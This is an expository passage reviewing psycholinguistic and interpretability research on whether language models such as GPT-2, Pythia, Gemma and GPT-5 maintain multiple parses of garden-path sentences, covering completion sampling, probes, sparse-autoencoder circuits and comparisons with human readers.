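| NP/Z | Even though the band left the party | "the party" is the subject of the next clause | 3% | 4% |
| Noun/Verb | Mary thinks that the pants suit | "suit" is a verb | about 40% | about 40% |

These are averages. In NP/S and Noun/Verb, the share varied a good deal between openings, and some NP/S openings led mostly to embedded clauses. In NP/Z, the object parse dominated for nearly every opening.

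Cues to the correct parse sharply changed the completions. When "that" came before the noun or a verb came after it, nearly all the NP/S completions had an embedded clause. For NP/Z, a comma or a following verb raised the share of completions with the correct parse from 3% or 4% to almost 100%. Aina and Linzen concluded that language models can consider several parses at once.

The results from completions are consistent with those from surprisal, the older method. For each NP/S sentence, Aina and Linzen compared the garden-path effect in surprisal with the share of completions that had an embedded clause. Sentences with a larger share tended to have a smaller effect, with a rank correlation of −0.70 for GPT-2 and −0.81 for the LSTM (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings). This pattern would be expected from a parser that weights its parses by probability.

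### Completions that mishandled a cue

The near-perfect shares hide a problem with NP/Z. These are two of GPT-2's completions of openings that already included the disambiguating verb ("began" and "was"):

- As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned.
- Once the child played the piano was ours, it was somewhat expected.

A clause that opens with a word like "As" needs a main clause after it. In the correct parse of the first sentence, "the tango began" is that main clause, so the sentence could have ended there. The completion adds a comma and a second main clause, as though "the tango began" were part of the "As" clause, which neither parse of the opening allows. Aina and Linzen estimate that 25% of GPT-2's completions of such openings and 8% of the LSTM's contain this error.

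Aina and Linzen rejected the reading of the first sentence as a loose list of two things that happened while the couple danced. The same pattern appeared in only 0.01% of completions when the opening also had a comma after "danced". If the models simply tended to join clauses with commas, they should have done so there too.

The automatic method generally counted these completions as correct, since "the tango" was the subject of "began". A share close to 100% therefore shows that "the tango" is no longer an object in the output, but it doesn't show that the models have fully worked out the new structure.

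In the Noun/Verb sentences, the models often ignored whether the earlier cue was singular or plural. GPT-2 continued "those city hopes" with "to become wealthier", which would need "that city", and "this desert trains" with "are closed", which would need "these". The LSTM's results varied even more. The models did not have this problem with the cue after the noun.

### Sampling settings

People who generate text with a language model seldom sample from its full distribution, because the occasional improbable word spoils the text. A common alternative, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable words that together make up, for example, 90% of the probability. Lowering the model's temperature setting also helps, by shifting probability towards the words that already have most of it. Aina and Linzen tried both methods on the NP/S openings without a cue.

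| How the program chose words | Embedded clause, GPT-2 | Embedded clause, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| From the full range | 27% | 19% |
| From the top 90% of probability | 24% | 18% |
| From the top 75% | 23% | 15% |
| From the top 60% | 22% | 15% |
| From the full range, temperature 0.6 instead of 1 | 23% | 14% |

They also used a search that follows 16 partial completions at a time and returns only the most probable one it finds for each opening. That completion had an embedded clause for 25% of openings with GPT-2 and 10% with the LSTM, so for most openings only the object parse appeared. Someone who looked only at these completions could easily conclude that the model had only one parse, even though the search doesn't change the probabilities the model computes after the opening. A test for several parses should therefore sample from the full range of completions.

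The results in the table also help with a harder problem, which is that sampling can produce a completion of the less expected parse by accident, even from a model that doesn't have that parse. Suppose a model has only the object parse of "Even though the band left the party" but, like all neural models, gives some probability to words that don't fit. If verbs like "was" and "went" together have 3% of the probability, the program will pick one about 3 times in 100. The model will then probably continue in a way that fits the verb, and the completion will count towards the less expected parse, even though the model didn't have that parse at the end of the opening.

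Accidents of this kind can't explain much of the NP/S result. If embedded clauses came only from improbable words, removing those words should have removed nearly all the clauses. But limiting GPT-2 to the top 60% of probability reduced the share of embedded clauses only from 27% to 22%. Aina and Linzen didn't repeat this test for NP/Z, where it might not have been very informative. Words that share 3% of the probability could all fall outside the top 60% whether or not they belong to a real second parse.

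### Whether 3% counts as keeping a parse

The two-control test would also help here. Someone could have GPT-2 complete "Even though the band abandoned the party", where "abandoned" needs an object, and count how many completions treat "the party" as the subject of the next clause. If about 3% did, as with "left", the result for "left" would be no evidence of a second parse. If only 0.1% did, most of the 3% for "left" would depend on that verb not needing an object.

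Aina and Linzen had no control of this kind for NP/S or NP/Z, because all their cues pointed to the correct parse. For Noun/Verb, they had cues for each parse. "This" lowered the share of completions with a verb, "these" raised it, and the ambiguous openings fell in between. The two-control test requires this pattern for a model whose output gives weight to both parses.

The best available evidence for NP/Z comes from Hanna and Mueller. "Was" had a higher probability after "signed the bill" than after "rejected the bill", so some of its probability depended on the verb being able to go without an object. They tested a different, smaller model, but their result suggests that the few NP/Z completions from GPT-2 weren't all accidents.

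If the weight is real, whether 3% is enough depends on the theory of parsing. In a fully parallel parser like Hale's, any weight above zero is enough to keep a parse available for later words. The garden-path effect for a parse with a weight of 0.03 would be −log₂ 0.03, or about 5 bits, compared with about 2 bits for a weight of 0.27. Jurafsky's parser drops a parse once the best one is about five times as probable. At 97 to 3, the ratio is 32 to 1, so it would have dropped the correct NP/Z parse long before the disambiguating word. With GPT-2's weights for NP/S, the ratio is 2.7 to 1, so it would have kept the embedded clause. The LSTM's ratio of 4.3 to 1 is close to the cut-off.

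A low weight for the correct parse also doesn't show that a model committed to the other parse too early. As Hanna and Mueller point out, a writer who meant the correct parse of an NP/Z sentence would normally put in a comma. The missing comma is therefore evidence for the object parse, and even an ideal parser that kept every parse would give the correct one a low weight. Showing that a model underrates the correct parse would require comparing its 3% with how often sentences that begin this way have that parse in ordinary text.

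Samples of 100 completions are also too small to estimate weights below 0.03 well. If a parse has a weight of 0.03, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 100 completions will fit it, so a count of zero for one opening is compatible with a weight of 0.03, 0.001 or 0. Word probabilities are better for such small values because they don't depend on a rare word being sampled.

### Newer models

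Both models in Aina and Linzen's study are tiny by current standards. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to repeating the study with newer models. Ding tested 24 openly available models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and sampled completions from 12 of them. The experiment examined how one garden-path sentence affects the next, so the models never completed an ambiguous opening on its own. They first received a full sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then continued a new one that began "While the nurse washed".

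After a garden-path sentence without a comma, up to 29% of a model's completions were garden-path sentences of the same type, also without a comma. When the first sentence had its comma, the figure was between 0.2% and 2.4%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Aina and Linzen's 3% and 4%, because Ding's openings stopped at the verb, before the ambiguous noun. But they show that newer models can give substantial probability to the structure that GPT-2 and the LSTM almost never produced, and that one earlier sentence without the comma can raise that probability many times over. A test that presents each opening by itself therefore measures the weight a model gives to the correct NP/Z parse only for text with no earlier sign of how the writer punctuates.

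Ding didn't test closed models, because the analysis required exact probabilities and access to the models' internal numbers. The results therefore don't cover the strongest models of 2026, which are closed.

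## Whether both parses are represented inside the model

Researchers test whether a language model represents both parses of "After the politician signed the bill" by examining its internal activations.

GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that work in layers. Each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers called activations, for every word read so far. The vector for "bill" starts as little more than a code for that word, and each layer adds information from earlier words. Later words can't change these vectors, so whatever the model computes about "bill" when it reads the word is still there after "was" arrives.

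### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a sentence from a model's activations. To look for the object parse, a researcher could take thousands of sentences that linguists have annotated, record the activations for a verb and a noun in each, and train the probe to predict whether the noun is the verb's object. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain enough information to determine this.

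The probe may have succeeded only by memorising which words tend to be objects. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that gives each word a random label. A probe that learns the random labels about as well as the real ones is probably memorising words.

Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the model uses the information. Activations preserve much about which words the model has read, and a powerful enough probe could work out the parse on its own from those words. To show that the model uses the parse, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's predictions change. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find where a property was encoded, deleted that part of the activations and measured how much the model's performance dropped.

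A probe can decode information that has little effect on the model's predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for the broader category a concept belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the category was often fairly easy to decode, but the directions that encoded it only weakly influenced the model's next word. Inspecting the probe more closely doesn't reliably show what affects the predictions, because the features most closely aligned with a probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

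### Recovering unfinished parses from GPT-2

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning built a probe that recovers the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. It learns to measure distances between vectors so that words with a direct grammatical link are close together. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) applied the probe to GPT-2 with the NP/Z sentence "Even though the band left the party went on". Before "went", the probe linked "party" to "left" as its object. The recovered structure changed at "went", because the vector for "went" was closer to the vector for "party" than the vector for "left" was. The vectors for "left" and "party" stayed the same.

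This could be partly an artefact of the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested probes of this kind on three other models and found that the probes tend to link nearby words. In "The mouse by the cat moves", for instance, a probe can link "moves" to the nearby "cat" instead of to its subject, "mouse". "Went" comes directly after "party", so a probe with this bias might link them whichever parse GPT-2 represented.

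Hewitt and Manning's probe also gives a single structure, with no probabilities, and it can't leave a word unattached. Eisape and colleagues therefore designed probes for partial parses, based on a parser that keeps a stack of words that still need to be linked. At each step, the parser makes the first of the top two words depend on the second, makes the second depend on the first, or reads the next word. The actions taken so far define the partial parse.

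After "Even though the band left the party", the top two words on the parser's stack are "left" and "party". Linking them makes "party" the object of "left", while reading the next word without linking them leaves "party" free to become the subject of the next clause.

Eisape and colleagues trained three probes to predict these actions from GPT-2's activations, using newspaper sentences with annotated structures.

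| Probe | What it uses to choose the next action |
|---|---|
| Geometric | The distance between the vectors of the top two words, and how deep each word seems to be in the sentence's structure |
| Small neural network | The vectors of the top two words, combined in any way the network can learn |
| No stack | The vectors of all earlier words and the list of actions so far |

The small neural network was best at recovering the links in new sentences. The probe without a stack was better at predicting individual actions but worse at building whole parses from them. Eisape and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-2 represents syntax in a stack-like way. However, the stack was part of the probe. It supplied the two words to compare, which made the probe's task easier whether or not GPT-2 tracks them in the same way.

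They then replaced "left" with "performed", which makes it harder to read "the party" as an object. The probe became more likely to leave "party" unattached, and GPT-2 gave "went on" a higher probability, so the outputs of the probe and the model changed in the same direction. But GPT-2 gave continuations that fit the object parse no lower a probability after "performed" than after "left", although that parse should have become less likely.

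### Editing the activations

Eisape and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses what their probes detect. They chose one of the two parses and made several small changes to the activations, each calculated to raise the probability the probe gave that parse. GPT-2 then continued its computation from the edited activations.

With the small neural network as the probe, the edits generally worked as intended. Edits towards the subject parse made continuations like "went on" more probable, and edits towards the object parse helped continuations that fit that parse. This happened in several layers of both the smallest and the largest GPT-2. The effect was strongest in layer 2 of the small model, where continuations of the subject parse became about eight times as probable on average. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, but 3 nats would be a twentyfold increase.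 An eightfold increase is 3 bits.)

Edits based on the other two probes didn't have the expected effects, so a probe may recover parses without identifying what the model uses. Eisape and colleagues also describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

The successful edits are evidence that GPT-2's next-word predictions depend on something like whether it attaches "party" to "left". They don't show that GPT-2 had both parses before the edit, because a model with only the object parse would also make "went on" more probable if its activations were changed to those of the subject parse. To find out whether a model has both parses at once, researchers need to look for something inside it that corresponds to each.

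### Features for subjects and objects

Hanna and Mueller looked for these in Pythia-70m and in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used the NP/S and NP/Z sentences described earlier, each with its two controls.

The individual numbers in a vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. In one model, for example, a single number was high for text about historical dates, objects in containers and the meaning of songs. Hanna and Mueller therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list.

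features = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

reconstructed *x* = *W*_d × features + *b*_d

Here *x* is the model's vector, each *W* and *b* is a set of numbers adjusted in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to *x* while keeping most features at 0. A feature that is above 0 for only a few words is often easier to interpret than one of the numbers in *x*. Each Pythia autoencoder had 32,768 features, and each Gemma autoencoder had 16,384.

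To find the features that matter, Hanna and Mueller measured how strongly the model favoured a continuation of the preferred parse over one of the correct parse. A feature's effect is how much this preference changes when the feature is set to 0. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated it:

effect ≈ activation of the feature × average slope

The slope is how fast the preference changes as the feature's activation changes, averaged over several points between 0 and the activation's actual value. For example, if a feature has an activation of 0.4 and the average slope is 0.5, its effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Hanna and Mueller kept features with an effect above 0.1 in Pythia. This left 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. With a slightly higher cut-off, they kept 182 and 179 in Gemma. They call each set of features, with the connections between them, a circuit.

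They labelled the features by hand, after looking at the text that activated each one most strongly. Most of Pythia's features detect a single word. One responds to "the", for instance, and it affected the choice between the parses although "the" fits both equally well. In the upper layers they also found features that track grammatical roles:

| Feature responds to | Example | Parse it supports |
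|---|---|---|
| Subjects of embedded clauses | "complaint" in "determine if a complaint has merit" | The correct NP/S parse |
| Objects, and nouns after prepositions | "hotel" in "He left the hotel" | The preferred parse of both types |
| Places where a subordinate clause could end | "2015" in "When it released alongside Fire Emblem Fates in June of 2015" | In NP/Z, the preferred parse if active at "bill" and the correct parse if active at "signed" |

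### Switching the features on and off

In the NP/Z sentence "After the politician signed the bill", Pythia gave a comma more probability than "was". A comma suggests that "the bill" is the object. Hanna and Mueller set the subject features at "bill" to 2 and the object features to 0. They also turned the end-of-clause features on at "signed" and off at "bill". "Was" then became more probable than the comma.

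In NP/S sentences, Pythia originally favoured the continuation with an embedded clause. This preference also reversed when Hanna and Mueller turned on the object features and turned off both the subject features and the features for verbs that introduce such clauses. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect in either case. The results were the same on nearly 16,000 sentences from the larger collection by Huang and colleagues, although Hanna and Mueller had used only 24 sentences of each type to find the features.

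In Gemma, the intervention also made "was" more probable than the comma in NP/Z. The NP/S reversal was less convincing. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to a billionth, but more than 99% of the probability was on other words, so the model may not have switched to the object parse.

These interventions show that the features can control the next word, but they were much stronger than the model's normal activations. The value of 2 in Pythia is about five to seven times these features' average activation in the ambiguous sentences. The intervention also turned one parse's features on and the other's off at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the less expected parse was contributing beforehand.

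The effect scores come closer to showing this, because they estimate how the output would change if a feature at its ordinary activation were removed. The NP/Z circuit contains features that favour each parse, so both parses seem to influence the output when the sentence is ambiguous. But the scores are approximate. They also measure the difference between two probabilities, so a feature that supports the subject parse could score well by making the comma less probable without making "was" more probable.

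### Whether both parses are active at once

Hanna and Mueller say that a model considers several parses if features for more than one are active on the same ambiguous input. In Pythia's upper layers, more than half the features for each parse were active on both NP/S and NP/Z sentences, and average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. Hanna and Mueller concluded that the model represents both parses.

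As with word probabilities, these averages could come from a model that has only one parse for each sentence, but the percentages partly rule this out. If no sentence activated both groups, the average shares of active features couldn't add up to more than 100%. Each share was above 50%, so if these are averages over sentences, some sentences must have activated both groups. The overlap could still be small. Averages of 52% would be possible even if only 4% of the sentences activated both groups.

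Hanna and Mueller recorded these activations only for ambiguous sentences, so we can't compare them with activations on the control sentences. In "rejected the bill", "the bill" has to be the object. If the subject features are as active there as after "signed the bill", they aren't evidence of a second parse. Hanna and Mueller argue that any activation is meaningful because each feature is inactive on almost all text. Random activation is therefore unlikely, but the features could still respond to a noun that follows a verb whether or not it can be a subject.

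Their other evidence comes from Eisape and colleagues' small-neural-network probe, which they retrained for Pythia. The probe rated "bill" as more likely to be the object in NP/Z sentences and the noun as more likely to be unattached in NP/S sentences. It gave both options moderate probability in every layer except the last, where it worked badly.

This time Hanna and Mueller tested the controls, and the results weaken the evidence. The probe usually gave more probability to the correct answer, though it did poorly on the NP/Z sentences that permit only the subject parse. But in most cases it also gave some probability to a parse the verb ruled out. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that the probe seems less sensitive to what the grammar permits than the model's own word probabilities are.

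A probe can divide probability between two parses even if the model represents only one. Suppose a model always has exactly one parse, but the probe can identify it only 80% of the time. A well-trained probe should then give that parse a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. These probabilities would look like the weights of a parallel parser, but they would measure how well the probe reads the activations.

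The probability that the probe gives to reading on also can't be taken as the weight of the subject parse. The parser that the probe imitates links an object to its verb only after the whole noun phrase is complete. In "signed the bill on taxes", it has to read on after "bill" and attach "on taxes" before it can make "bill" the object. So even if the model has only the object parse, the probe should give some probability to reading on, because more description of "the bill" may follow.

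Hanna and Mueller also checked which features influenced the probe's output. In layers 3 and 4, where many of the syntactic features are, 35% to 45% of the features in their circuits were also among the most important for the probe. This suggests that the probe picks up some of the information the model uses. It also means the probe and the circuits aren't independent evidence for a second parse.

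### How much of the mechanism the circuits capture

To check how well a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour, Hanna and Mueller turned off the features outside it and calculated a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no features) ÷ (preference with the full model − preference with no features)

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference between the two continuations. Pythia's circuits scored 0.20 for NP/S and 3.48 for NP/Z, and Gemma's scored 0.07 and 0.23. Hanna and Mueller think 3.48 probably means the circuit lacks many features that favour the preferred parse. Scores near 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, which is too many to label by hand.

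The low scores don't invalidate the intervention results, since a few features can control an outcome without explaining all of it. But the labelled features aren't enough to estimate how much weight each parse has, because most of the mechanism is unlabelled, and the unlabelled features could belong mainly to one parse or to neither.

### Answering questions about the sentence

If these features were parts of a parse in the psycholinguists' sense, the model should also use them to work out who did what. Hanna and Mueller tested this with questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they asked "Did the boy smile?" and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The correct answers are yes and no. Pythia scored exactly 50%, the same as a model that always gives the same answer. Gemma answered 83% of the NP/S questions and 71% of the NP/Z questions correctly.

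They then found the features behind Gemma's answers and compared them with those that had influenced the next word. The two sets shared no features for NP/S sentences and 0.2% of their combined features for NP/Z sentences. Turning the subject and object features up or down made little difference to Gemma's accuracy. The most important features for the questions had nothing to do with either parse, and many promoted "Yes" or "No". Some of the "Yes" features usually respond to phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

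Hanna and Mueller concluded that Gemma neither repairs its first parse nor builds a new one to answer the questions. But the near-zero overlap is between two sets of features chosen by a cut-off, and the sets for predicting the next word account for less than a quarter of Gemma's preference. Features below the cut-off could still carry information from the sentence to the answer. Even so, the result makes it less safe to assume that a feature labelled "subject" is part of an interpretation the model uses for other purposes. Such a feature may mostly help predict that a verb comes next.

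### Representing an ambiguity and recognising it

Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. A model could have active features for "the bill" as both subject and object without marking the two as alternatives or choosing between them. They point out that people use ambiguity for jokes and politeness, and that understanding these requires noticing the ambiguity. Their experiments don't test whether models notice the ambiguity.

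One sign that a model recognizes the ambiguity would be a feature that is active after "signed the bill" but not after "rejected the bill" or "arrived the bill". *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looked for a similar signal in questions by training probes to separate ambiguous ones from clear ones. It also tested whether changing a few activation values could make a model decline to answer. Those questions were ambiguous about what someone wants to know, so the paper leaves open whether models also detect that a sentence has two grammatical structures.

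A parallel parser like Hale's doesn't need to recognise ambiguity, since nothing in it has to register that there was more than one structure.

### Newer methods and larger models

Hanna and Mueller think transformers in general probably have the mechanisms they found, but they tested only two models, both very small by 2026 standards. Their results also depend on sparse autoencoders, and researchers have since questioned whether these work well for sentences whose structure emerges over several words.

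Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time*, which Mueller co-wrote, that a standard sparse autoencoder treats each word's vector as independent of the others. They built an alternative that splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier words and a part that is new. They then compared the methods on Gemma-2-2b with sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. When they grouped words by feature similarity, the standard autoencoders put "old" and "man" together, as in the misleading parse. Groups based on the new method's predictable part matched the correct parse.

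They also compared 50 garden-path sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the subject, verb and object phrases stayed about the same in the predictable part but varied greatly with standard autoencoders. Lubana and colleagues reason that a model can't yet know the right parse at "man", so it must store all the valid parses in the same vector. This is an assumption, since a model could instead store only the likelier parse and switch to the other at the next word. They didn't test whether changing the predictable part would change how the model continues these sentences. Their results suggest that Hanna and Mueller's features miss part of the structure, but don't show that the missing part contains a second parse.

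Ding provides the best evidence from larger models, using vectors directly instead of autoencoder features. In one experiment, the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" made models more likely to treat a noun as an object in the next sentence. Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", where "the deer" is clearly the subject. This left 37% of the effect on average across nine models, and almost none in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. The vectors for "the deer" therefore contain information about its grammatical role, and the models use that information.

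Ding also trained a probe to tell object nouns from subject nouns in seven of these models. It was right 96% to 99% of the time, even on sentences punctuated differently from its training sentences. But shifting the vectors towards "subject" along the probe's direction beat random shifts at reducing the effect in only three models. Replacing the whole vectors worked better in six. The models evidently use information spread over several directions, even though the role is easy to decode along one.

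The probe was trained on nouns with a single role, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the vectors for "the deer" also contain a weaker version of the subject parse before the model processes "ran". Testing that would require applying the two-control comparison to the vectors and reporting the results for each sentence.

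## What language models do after the ambiguity is resolved

After "While the man hunted the deer ran", a fully parallel parser should treat the deer as the one running and leave open what the man was hunting, since it only has to shift weight to the correct parse. A serial parser that had only the parse with the deer as the object of "hunted" has to build the correct one, and it may fail or build it only partly. If a model still treats the deer as the object after reading "ran", that seems to be evidence that it never had both parses.

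This inference is weak in both directions for a transformer. When the model processes "ran", its attention mechanism lets it use the vectors of all the earlier words, and it can use them again at every later word. A model that had only the object parse could therefore work out the correct one at "ran", without the delay that would reveal the same limitation in a human reader.

A model that kept both parses can still misinterpret the sentence. Its vectors for "the deer" were computed when the object parse was more likely and are not updated afterward, and the model may still use them when it processes later words.

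### How often people keep the wrong interpretation

People often don't fully discard the first parse. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) had students read sentences like "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then answer "Did Bill hunt the deer?" Under the correct parse, the sentence doesn't mean that he did, so the researchers counted "yes" as an error. In the control, "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", the pheasant is the object of "hunted".

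When 36 students read at their own pace, they wrongly answered "yes" after 29% of the garden-path sentences and 11% of the controls. With a longer description of the deer ("that was brown and graceful"), the figures rose to 44% and 16%. Students were about as confident in these wrong answers as in their correct ones.

To check whether these readers had simply never found the correct parse, Christianson and colleagues gave another group sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor". After each sentence, readers answered one question about one of its two clauses. They correctly said "yes" 88% of the time when asked whether the steak fell, but they also said "yes" 62% of the time when asked whether Harry chewed it. Since these percentages add up to 150%, readers must have been ready to say "yes" to both questions on at least half the trials.

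No single parse makes the steak both the object of "chewed" and the subject of "fell". Christianson and colleagues think readers give "fell" its subject but don't finish removing the steak from the first clause. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) attribute such errors to competition between two structures (*Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*). We can't tell from either explanation how many parses readers had before "fell". A reader who had ranked both parses could have stored the idea that Harry chewed the steak before reaching "fell", and still remember it after dropping the parse it came from.

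### A retained parse or a plausible guess

A reader who parses the sentence correctly might still answer "yes", because a man who is hunting near a deer is probably hunting that deer. Christianson and colleagues distinguished this guess from a retained parse by using verbs such as "dress" and "bathe". "Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself, so a reader who correctly parses "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" has no reason to think that she dressed the baby.

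Two experiments, each with 16 students, compared these verbs with ordinary ones. One control reversed the clauses ("The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed") and the other added a comma after the verb. The table gives the percentage of wrong "yes" answers.

| Verb | Control used | Garden path | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("hunted", "wrote") | Clauses reversed | 75% | 49% |
| Ordinary | Comma | 72% | 42% |
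| Reflexive ("dressed", "bathed") | Clauses reversed | 66% | 13% |
| Reflexive | Comma | 57% | 11% |

With ordinary verbs, readers made well over half as many errors without a garden path as with one, so a single wrong answer about the deer is poor evidence of a retained parse. With reflexive verbs, most of the errors disappeared when the garden path was removed, so a wrong answer about the baby is much more likely to come from the first parse.

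### The same questions for people and models

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave 456 sentence-question pairs to people and to language models from five families. Ten people responded to each pair. The sentences included both kinds of verb and both clause orders. Some sentences with ordinary verbs had an implausible object, such as a child instead of a deer.

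People correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" but only 37.0% of questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" The 37.0% figure includes the sentences with reversed clauses, which aren't garden paths. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%, and Google's Gemma-2-27B averaged 74%.

The versions that were hard for people were also hard for many models. These models made more errors on garden-path sentences and on sentences with plausible objects, and the garden path increased errors more with verbs like "wash". For people, plausibility mattered more than sentence structure. With ordinary verbs and plausible objects, the effect of structure wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer about the deer is "not necessarily", although they scored "no" as correct.

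They also asked models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models split more than 90% of the reversed sentences correctly, and every model did worse on the garden-path sentences. A guess about what the man was hunting matters less here because the task is to rewrite the sentence, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the first parse. A model can split a reversed sentence at "while" without working out who did what, whereas nothing marks the boundary in the garden-path version.

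Later that year, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reported a larger comparison, which tested 31 models on seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people and from GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. GPT-5 can write out reasoning before it answers, and the researchers ran it at low and high reasoning effort.

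| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, unambiguous version | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 30% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 19% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
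| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 42% | 65% | 98% | 94% |

These scores need to be compared with scores on the unambiguous versions. At low effort, GPT-5 did slightly worse on "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" than on the garden path, so a retained parse can't be the main reason for its errors. People did only slightly better on the reversed sentences, with 19.1% correct compared with 13.3% on the garden paths. The question about the policeman has a similar problem, since someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights.

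The question about the chef is a better test. GPT-5 almost always answered it correctly when the sentence had "which was" before "hired", but its accuracy fell by 33 percentage points without those words. Some of its errors therefore seem to come from reading "hired" as the main verb.

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 47% on garden paths and 94% on the other structures. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that garden paths require a model to discard an interpretation, whereas the other structures mostly require it to hold more in memory. But GPT-5 averaged only about 65% on the unambiguous versions of the garden paths. The ambiguity therefore accounts for roughly 18 points of the gap, and the questions themselves account for much of the rest.

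The high-effort scores show that GPT-5 can usually find the right answer if it first goes over the sentence in writing, but not which parses it had when it first processed the sentence. The human participants couldn't go over the sentence this way, because each word disappeared after 400 milliseconds and they had five seconds to answer. Even an immediate answer may not depend on a parse, since Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma answered such questions using features unrelated to either parse.

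### Traces in the next sentence

Ding offers better evidence that models retain the first parse, finding that a garden-path sentence makes them favour the object parse of the next sentence, such as one that begins "While the nurse washed the baby". To isolate the effect of the abandoned parse, Ding varied whether the verb in the first sentence could take an object ("hunted") or couldn't ("slept"), and whether a comma followed it.

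trace of the object parse = ("hunted" − "slept", without a comma) − ("hunted" − "slept", with a comma)

Each term is the log odds that the model treats the noun in the new sentence as an object. The trace was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72 in natural-log units, so the abandoned parse roughly doubled the odds. The average is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object ("While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods").

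A guess about what the man was hunting can't easily explain this result, because "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods" can lead to the same guess, and the calculation subtracts its effect. Ding also checked whether models had merely learned that the writer leaves out commas. For this check, Ding replaced the comma version with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which has no comma either, but "they" can't be the object of "hunted". The trace was still two thirds as large as with the comma version.

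The garden-path sentence also had an opposite effect. The more surprising "ran" was, the less strongly models predicted an object at the next garden path. Ding traced this effect to the vectors the model computed from "ran" onwards, not to those for "the deer", which contain most of the remaining information about the object parse. So after the disambiguating word, the context contains information about both parses, in different places.

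This is strong evidence that the wrong parse persists, but not that it was ever the only one. The trace was larger when the model had more strongly expected an object after the verb. A model that had given some weight to both parses, but much more to the object parse, could have left the same trace in vectors it can't revise. Similarly, outside grammar, when Ding gave models a statement and then corrected it, the original value still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models.

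### Completing a sentence after the disambiguating words

Another approach is to end the prompt just after the disambiguating words and let the model continue. The faulty completions in Aina and Linzen's study, such as the one about the tango and the paparazzi, suggested that models don't always adopt a complete new structure. Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, tested this with openings like "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill".

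The words "that he had arranged to pay" can at first be read as a complement clause, which gives what the householder said, or as a relative clause, which identifies the builder he spoke to. Readers prefer the complement clause. The next words, "that the bill", fit only the relative-clause reading, because they begin what the householder told the builder. A grammatical completion therefore needs a verb for "the bill", as in "was fair". One model instead wrote "in two weeks", as though "the bill" were the object of "pay".

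Cao and Schuler adapted 30 openings from a 1992 eye-tracking study and sampled 50 completions of each from models of different sizes in five families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2. They used an automatic parser to classify a completion as grammatical if "the bill" was the subject of a clause. In a check of 100 completions, the parser classified 98 correctly. Larger models produced a smaller share of grammatical completions (p < 0.005).

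Small models may do better here without being better at parsing. Cao and Schuler suspected that their output is less affected by the beginning of the sentence. A model that isn't influenced by "arranged to pay" can treat "that the bill" as the start of a clause, and its continuation will count as a success. To test this, they removed the words that make a relative clause possible, leaving "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical completion. Small models tended to continue as if a new clause had begun. Larger models more often continued as if "that" were a typing error, with phrases like "to the landlord".

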